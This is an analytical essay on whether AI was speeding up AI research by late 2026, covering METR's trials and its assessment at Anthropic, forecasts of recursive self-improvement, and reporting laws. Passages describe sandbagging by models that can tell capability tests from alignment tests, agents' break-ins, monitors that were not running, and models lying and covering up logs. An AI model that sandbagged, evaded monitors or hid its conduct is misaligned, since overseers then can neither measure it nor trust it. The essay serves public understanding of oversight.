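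AI may also write more lines than a person would to do the same job. METR's early trial with developers suggested, very roughly, 1.8 times as many. If that holds at Anthropic, eight times the code would be about 4.4 times after adjusting for the extra lines. By the same steps, a researcher would then be about 2.1 times as productive and research about 1.5 times as fast. Some of the remaining code may hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

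Cotra would rather know what fraction of code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. That fraction would reflect how much authority people have handed over and how much typing they have saved. But a company might let AI approve its own work out of haste, and a careful company might keep human reviewers for a model that no longer needed them. The figure would be most useful alongside a count of the mistakes that got through.

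### METR's trials with developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the best-known controlled trial of AI's effect on programmers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

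That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR doesn't trust the second result, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from taking part. It believes that the true gain was larger than the one it measured, and that developers in early 2026 were getting more from AI than they had a year before, but it calls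 its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

Controlled trials are likely to fail just when people need them, because the more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks. Cotra suggested an easier option for AI companies, which is to give a new tool to some teams before others and compare their output.

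### Why people overestimate their own gains

Surveying staff is much easier than running a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both answers could be right, because a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of days, even though her project barely needed it.

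Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers instead of the people doing the work.

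Informal polls are even weaker evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff estimated in Slack polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast in October. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

### Counting discoveries

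The rate of discovery is closer to what matters than any of these, but measuring it requires counting discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gathered the public records it could find in August 2026. Discovery of software security weaknesses had accelerated sharply, and mathematical results had accelerated somewhat. Optimisations, which make a program or algorithm more efficient, showed no dramatic change, although they are the closest of the three to AI research. METR thought AI companies might well have made discoveries that they hadn't disclosed.

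Public contests can give a cleaner measure of what AI agents contribute. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR (2026) proposed tracking agents' contributions to contests like this because there is a record of human progress to compare them with. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed took people about 16 hours of work, which would cost about $2,500. If agents could repeatedly make the same improvement for much less, that would be a good sign of automation. At the time of the proposal, they had made only small contributions.

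Other reports of AI improving algorithms are harder to interpret. METR (2026) pointed out that people mostly publish the successes, and that it is hard to compare an agent's contribution with the human effort it replaced.

Growth in computing power can also look like better research. Kwa says Anthropic's computing power is tripling every year. In Greenblatt's formula, that raises the effective input to research about 1.6-fold a year even if AI gives the researchers no help. So investigators have to check whether computing power is growing faster than before, and then estimate how much of any remaining acceleration is due to AI. METR attempted this at Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR examined figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on agents, and became confident that faster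 growth in training compute wasn't the cause of the acceleration.

Measuring the overall pace also takes time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters about a two-year period in which every four months would bring as much progress as a typical year between 2018 and 2024. This definition works well for resolving a forecast, but two years is twice as long as Cotra expects all of crunch time to last.

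### How the developers themselves could miss it

Developers could miss the start because the change might be gradual. Bowman expected the stage in which AI greatly speeds up research to come on "gradually and somewhat ambiguously". If research sped up by 5% a month, no month would feel very different from the last, but the pace would double in about 14 months. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in November 2026 that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who could see all of it.

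Developers might also look for the wrong signs. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the verdict of very low risk, but asked Anthropic for more indicators that would change early.

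Another possibility is that the models underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A misaligned model could do this on tests of research ability to avoid attention. Anthropic reported no sign of sandbagging in Opus 5, but METR found in November that recent models were getting better at distinguishing tests of their aims from tests of their abilities. A model that can do this could in principle behave well on the first kind and deliberately fail the second. It would still have trouble hiding its ability from staff who used it every day unless it also did worse work for them, and holding back on research itself would delay crunch time.

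The developers might see all the evidence and still not act, because nobody has agreed what would count as an alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in a 2017 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He cited a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm, in his view, lets everybody leave the building without looking foolish. He expected no such signal for AGI, and thought respected experts would still be calling it distant when it was close.

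Companies have since written down thresholds that come closer to an alarm. Anthropic's is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the overall pace of its progress. But a threshold is little help if the company can't measure its pace precisely enough to tell whether it has crossed it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that its pace had not yet doubled, while in the private version of its report it put the central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

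The threshold may also be too high. Kwa calculates that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of progress, and that this would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. Meanwhile, growing computing power would speed up progress without counting towards the threshold.

### Why leaders hesitate

Suppose a company's leaders think there is a 30% chance that crunch time has begun, and they have an indicator that goes off 80% of the time if it has begun and 20% of the time if it hasn't. In 100 such situations, crunch time would have begun in 30, and the indicator would go off in 24 of those. It would also go off in 14 of the other 70, so 24 of the 38 alarms would be correct. The probability that crunch time has begun is therefore about 63% after an alarm. If the indicator stays quiet, the probability falls to about 10%.

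If the leaders stopped because of an alarm, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that they had stopped for nothing. They might also disagree about the odds. Someone who put the odds at 10% before the alarm would raise them to only 31% afterward, and could reasonably say that the alarm was probably false.

A second indicator, equally good and independent of the first, would raise the probability from 63% to 87%, and a third would raise it to 96%. But real indicators overlap, since a big increase in computing power could push up benchmark scores, task lengths and the rate of improvement together. If the second indicator always goes off when the first does, the probability stays at 63%.

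Whether 63% is high enough depends on how bad it would be to act too early or too late. If both mistakes were equally bad, the leaders should act on any probability above 50%. If acting too late were ten times worse, they should act on anything above about 9%. In that case, they should act even when the indicator gives no alarm, so the indicator should not affect their decision.

Leaders hesitate partly because a pause would hurt their own company, through lost sales and perhaps a lost lead, while a missed crunch time could harm everyone. Bowman wrote that a clearly unwarranted pause would cost a company a great deal and threaten its credibility for no real benefit. This is a serious worry, because people who had seen one false alarm would be slower to believe the next.

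A leader who wanted to be 90% sure that crunch time had begun would need all three independent indicators. If the second and third each took two months to arrive, waiting for them would use up a third of a twelve-month crunch time. Strong precautions also take a long time to set up, so Bowman wanted evaluations to leave a buffer and trigger before the danger arrives. A buffer will produce more false alarms, and a company that wants one has to accept that in advance.

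Both mistakes do less harm if the first response is small. A company that is 30% sure could start a trial among its own teams, invite outside investigators in, and move some of its AI labour to safety work. These steps would be worth taking even if the alarm proved false. The company would need much better evidence to justify stopping a training run for months, especially if its competitors carried on.

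## Had crunch time begun by the end of 2026?

By November 2026, AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic a good deal. People still directed most of the work, so crunch time hadn't begun in the full sense, in which AI systems do most of the research. Experts disagreed about whether that point was months or years away. The disagreement grew much sharper on 5 November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its historical pace, mostly because of AI. Some forecasters brought their predictions forward by years, while others thought heavier spending explained much of the speed-up.

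### What the companies claimed in September

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research it had automated. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading is the fourth level on the company's scale, and people still supervise work at that level. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so the measured share could also rise if the grader became more generous. *2027*, by the newsletter writer therandomarchivist, adds that more than 90% of the tasks involved AI at least as a collaborator, and that about 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on the company's main internal platform in August.

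A share of 26% is well short of a majority of the research. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would pass half in about February 2027, but the remaining tasks may be harder.

In the same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. By August, according to therandomarchivist, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agents for every human workday. That figure measures how long the agents ran, not whether they found anything useful. OpenAI's next goal is a fully automated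 AI researcher by March 2028.

Google's leaders made similar claims in October. Co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. All three companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, so METR's study was stronger evidence, because it came from an outside group that had seen one company's internal data.

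### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They looked at computing power, staff numbers, AI use, and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

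The investigators asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. For the first question they relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because METR was also unsure what the index measures and how to interpret the other evidence. Most project staff came to accept the doubling, but Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*,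 reported disagreement within the team. METR had thought beforehand that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because discoveries get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR offered two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison unfair to it.

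A third possibility, which Naam argues for in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public record came from catching up with the leaders. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while by doing what others have already shown to be possible. METR also said that an unusually slow early period might have made its estimate too high.

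The acceleration is much harder to see in public data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that three of the models METR considered, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, and that Anthropic had released none of them. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reported that METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared and no change in the underlying pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend, but nobody outside the company can test them.

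Like other benchmarks, the index leaves out the messier parts of research, where AI may be improving more slowly. But METR said its estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes understated how much a new model helped in practice.

### What the 80% refers to

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's extra speed in October 2026. This doesn't mean that AI did 80% of the company's research or produced 80% of its progress. If Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The 80% doesn't apply to the whole year's gain, because METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

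Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. Under the formula from Greenblatt that Kwa used, researchers would have to be about 2.6 times as productive to speed up progress that much with computing power held fixed.

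The twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls was twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the gain were real, progress would be almost four times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, about double what METR measured. In interviews, METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, but it also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

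The weakest part of the 80% figure is its treatment of computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but companies also use a lot of computing power for experiments. The economist Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, because extra ideas are of little use if nobody can test them.

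If AI made Anthropic's researchers 1.7 times as productive and the company also gave them 1.7 times as much computing power, progress would be 1.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. About 55% of that gain would come from the researchers' extra productivity and the rest from the extra computing power. If the same split applies to METR's 80%, AI's direct share falls to about 44%. Tadepalli also puts it under half, and says his conclusion doesn't depend on this formula. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration, though they left open how much came from AI.

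AI arguably still caused the part of the gain that Tadepalli subtracts, because Anthropic would have had less reason to run so many experiments without it. That matters less for predicting an intelligence explosion, because a company can copy better software at once but has to pay for more chips and wait for someone to build them. If nearly half of the gain came from chips, the feedback loop in software is weaker than the figure of 1.7 implies.

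### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

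Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day the report came out. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He wrote that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would have been commercially damaging and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under its safety policy.

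His reason is plausible, since a recipe for faster AI research would be dangerous in the way he describes. But it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further gains over the next 12 months. The redactions matter most for this finding, because the short forecasts depend heavily on it and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR itself wasn't confident in the finding, because its understanding of the possible limits had changed several times as it learned more.

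Critics also asked how independent METR could be when it needs the companies' cooperation. Mother Jones reported that one co-author had turned down a job offer Anthropic made during the project. METR's updated policy would require someone in that position to withdraw. METR said none of its employees owned shares in Anthropic, though it had acknowledged in May that some had strong social ties to people at AI companies. Nothing suggests these ties changed the result. METR disclosed them, and its report wasn't flattering to a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

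### OpenAI's smaller number

OpenAI published its own study later in November, with richer data than METR's report. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving, on a measure similar to METR's main one. AI was still valuable to OpenAI's staff, many of whom were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

The two results could both be right. OpenAI was nearer the frontier in 2024, so it had less catching up to do. The measures may also weight skills differently. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, in which progress at the top end depends more on mathematics. If OpenAI's measure is closer to Epoch's, it would pick up less of an acceleration in coding. OpenAI had also paused some training after its agents' break-ins, which could have held back its scores. AI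 may also really have been helping Anthropic more.

Whatever its cause, OpenAI's result makes it less likely that the whole industry had doubled its pace and more likely that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. It is only weak evidence that Anthropic itself wasn't moving quickly in October.

OpenAI also measured how long a task its agents could complete in the company's real research work. Naam used this and a similar chart from Google to calculate that agents reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

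Part of that gap arises because METR's benchmark measures how long a task would take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even the full factor of ten would leave the estimates three or four times too long. A fixed gap would also only delay progress on real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if task length doubled every four months. Naam's better point is that the gap was growing, because the length of real tasks at OpenAI increased much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

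Short tasks are consistent with METR's estimate, in which AI sped research up mostly by helping people. A researcher who hands over a hundred ten-minute jobs a day could get a lot more done. But short tasks make it much harder to argue that AI will run research by itself within a year, because that would require agents to work for weeks without going wrong.

OpenAI's safety rating seems at first to conflict with its study. On 17 November it published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which rated Astra High for AI self-improvement. According to therandomarchivist, Astra was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released outside the company, and Sol didn't receive it. In one test, each model had to speed up the training of a small language model. Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87%, making training 1.75 times as fast, while Sol cut it by 14.59%, making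 it about 1.17 times as fast. The test used short experiments on a single type of chip, so a model could quickly see whether an idea worked.

The rating is a judgement of what a model can do, while the study measured how fast the company was moving. A new model might take months to change the pace of research, and OpenAI's study couldn't yet have shown much effect from a model that had just come out. Improving a small training program is also a much more limited task than choosing the next big experiment.

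Other tests from the autumn are similar. RSI Arena, published in October, gave ten AI agents an untuned language model and a budget for experiments. All ten turned it into a working assistant, and the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, typically closed 76% of the gap to a reference model. That is an impressive amount of unsupervised work, but the agents were trying to match something people had already built.

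### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project made the biggest public revision. It had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and an intelligence explosion follows. Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director and the most bullish of the group, had recently put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. On 10 November all six forecasters wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down significantly. They also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Kokotajlo said he was "scared, sad, and angry".

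Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher might arrive.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
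| Extend the growing help that each extra point on the capabilities index gives to research | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming that software progress feeds on itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their old model in which AI speeds progress up 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but several of the methods start from data about one company, Anthropic, and will all be wrong if its figures are unusual. Most of the simple methods also leave out the effect of further automation on the pace of research, which would bring the dates forward if this feedback is strong. The February date moved later when the forecasters also required AI to have sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May, because slower growth up to then makes it less likely that AI will suddenly take over research.

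Their old model also gives a reason for caution. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. If a study like METR's would find such a speed-up 80% of the time when it was real and 20% of the time when it wasn't, finding one should raise a 4% probability to only about 14%. Lifland and colleagues moved much further because they had other evidence and had come to doubt the old model. But their last method treats the 1.7 as a fact, when it is an estimate built on METR's guess about the share due to AI.

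On 12 October, before METR's report came out, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, moved his best guess for the year of full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. He had worried that AI would become excellent at coding without learning which experiments were worth running, but results on a benchmark called TasteVal suggested that this judgement was improving. According to therandomarchivist, performance on one of the benchmark's measures was doubling about every three months, while performance on a stricter one, which looks at the quality of the final result for a fixed budget, was doubling every 14.6 months. Over a year, the first rate gives about a 16-fold gain and the second less than a twofold gain.

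Paul Christiano gave the most alarming forecast, in three days of talks and a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Mowshowitz summarised his view as very rapid progress very soon, with AI possibly taking over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government.

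Cotra wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", meaning that this would happen if the trend simply continued. In October 2025 she had expected AI that beats the best experts only in the early 2030s. She expected that AI systems that came through such a feedback loop could quickly develop new weapons and easily overpower humanity. She also agreed with a sceptic that METR's report left out too much, and said the debate most urgently needed far more and better concrete evidence.

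These warnings are at one end of a range of views. Mother Jones reported that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most thought the extreme risks were a few years away, and that predicting an overthrow by May was an outlier. The group is also small and its members influence one another (Cotra and Christiano are married), so several of them changing their minds in the same month is weaker evidence than the same number of strangers doing so. Mowshowitz, who is usually among the more worried, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought some people were overreacting.

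Sceptics also argue that recent gains in AI came with huge increases in money and computing power, which might not continue, and that AI could become very good at its own research without setting off an intelligence explosion. This view fits OpenAI's study well, but it fits Anthropic's figures less well unless Tadepalli or Naam is right about where the extra speed came from.

### Reading the same evidence

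People's reactions in November depended heavily on what they already believed. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate surprised him. Mowshowitz barely changed his view because he had already believed what the companies were saying about themselves. He thought many of the people revising their forecasts were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. Naam focused on what Anthropic had kept out of the report.

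Commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on her colleagues' report, read it as showing that the company already had. The threshold requires AI's contribution alone to double the pace. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace has to reach 2.25 times the old one to meet that requirement. METR's central estimate is lower, but its range extends well above 2.25. Under Tadepalli's accounting, Anthropic would be much further from the threshold.

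The delay is more worrying than the disagreement. METR thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but the public did not learn this until 5 November, 16 weeks later. If a twelve-month crunch time had started in mid-July, almost a third of it would have passed by then. Four investigators had needed eleven weeks to reach even an uncertain answer, with access that METR described as unprecedented.

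## Would governments know in time to act?

Anthropic let METR look inside the company, though no law required it to, and that is how the public learned in November 2026 that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Governments would probably also learn about the start of crunch time from a company that chose to tell them or from outsiders it had invited. The reporting laws of late 2026 cover catastrophic risks and serious accidents, but not the speed of research.

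### Why the start could stay hidden

Outsiders mostly judge AI companies by the products they sell, but a company's strongest model may be one it keeps for its own staff, as Anthropic was doing in August 2026.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company normally has to sell its best model, because otherwise a rival with a better product would take its customers. But if its rivals fall far enough behind, it can sell something slightly better than their products and keep its best model to itself, as the leading company does in the *AI 2027* scenario. So a company has the strongest motive to hide its lead when it is well ahead, which is also when outsiders have the least to compare it with.

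Companies in a close race also have reasons to keep secret how fast they are progressing. Reporting very fast progress invites competitors to study and copy them, and reporting slow progress may drive away investors. Cotra also wanted companies to report the worst cases of model misbehaviour in internal use, such as lying about something important and covering up the logs, but companies would find that embarrassing. She considered having a third party collect the figures and publish an anonymous industry average. This would only partly help, because there are so few companies that people could guess whose figures were whose.

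As a smaller change, companies could publish their highest internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they had released anything. They might accept this because they don't treat scores as sensitive. Staff might also leak the news, which Cotra thought very plausible, but she doubted that rumours from San Francisco parties could persuade policymakers in Washington, London or Brussels to do anything with serious drawbacks.

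### What companies have to report

Three American states and the European Union have reporting laws for the developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Internal use | Automation of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | No duty to report it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Confidential summaries on a similar schedule | No duty to report it |
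| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Risk framework and periodic summaries | Not among its main provisions |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Unclear for models that a company doesn't sell | A capability to consider, with no set indicators |

California's law was the first such law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires companies to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. But the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally indefinitely without publishing a report.

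A separate duty covers internal use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Faster research isn't an incident, so a company could send an honest summary every quarter without mentioning that its research had doubled in speed.

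Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company's framework included a limit on automated research, the company would be legally bound by it. But the law doesn't require such a limit, and to change its framework a company only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The duty to report accidents is also narrow. Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test meant to provoke that behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether the July attack on Hugging Face qualified. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, which became public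 only in September, probably didn't. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). Few are known to have caused harm, so most would fall below California's threshold too.

The public doesn't see the summaries of internal-use risk, which are exempt from California's public-records law, and officials must limit access to staff who need the information. An earlier draft of SB 53 may have been more open, since Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section of the August 2025 version under the heading "Internal use assessment publication". The law expressly allows state officials to pass accident reports to the federal government, but it has no matching provision for the summaries.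 The advocacy group ARI complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

New York's law closes some of these gaps. Under the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive similar summaries. Developers will need the office's agreement to use a different schedule, and the office may share the summaries with other parts of government. Developers must report accidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. From 2028 the office will also write an annual report, which can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report could therefore cover automated research, but companies don't have to send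 the office figures on it.

The final version of New York's law dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Cotra had called whistleblower protection important for transparency, and it matters most when the evidence exists only inside a company. Enforcement will begin in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so the law wasn't in effect when METR found that Anthropic had sped up.

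Illinois went further on audits with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are complying with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Their safety frameworks must deal with the risks of internal use (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and employees who raise concerns will have confidential channels and legal protection (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). But the audit requirement starts only in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), and an annual audit could miss most of a twelve-month crunch time.

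The EU's duties apply to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act is ambiguous about whether these duties cover models a company uses only internally. One of its recitals exempts purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the duties. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, includes automating AI research among the capabilities they should consider when they look for risks, but it doesn't set standard measures of how far automation has gone. The July 2026 amendments postponed a different set of duties, those for high-risk uses of AI, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

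### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have so far learned more about the speed of research from voluntary arrangements than from any law. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. By then METR's investigators had been working at Anthropic for a month.

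What such evaluators can tell a government depends on who sets the terms. Anthropic did not pay METR but could redact METR's report, and OpenAI had set limits on the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators who need a company's invitation may also worry about being invited back, even if the company never pressures them.

Under the Illinois law, a developer hires its own auditor, as public companies do for their accounts, so the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators responded to concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying who could be an auditor and adding rules to protect proprietary information. Developers will also pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law. In New York, developers will pay the state office's costs in proportional shares, but the officials will work for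 the state.

The White House accord is weaker than either. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it. An external auditor might still have found that OpenAI's monitors weren't running during the July tests. But a company could pass an audit of its controls while its research was accelerating very fast.

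### What the September paper proposed

The day before the signing, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which asks governments for much more than this. The 22 include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), so their proposals don't commit their employers. They judged that existing laws either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what companies should measure.

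They suggested that companies report three kinds of information to governments and outside auditors.

- **Whether an intelligence explosion is likely.** Companies would report how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. These figures would help economists estimate whether more AI labour could keep progress accelerating when chips are scarce.
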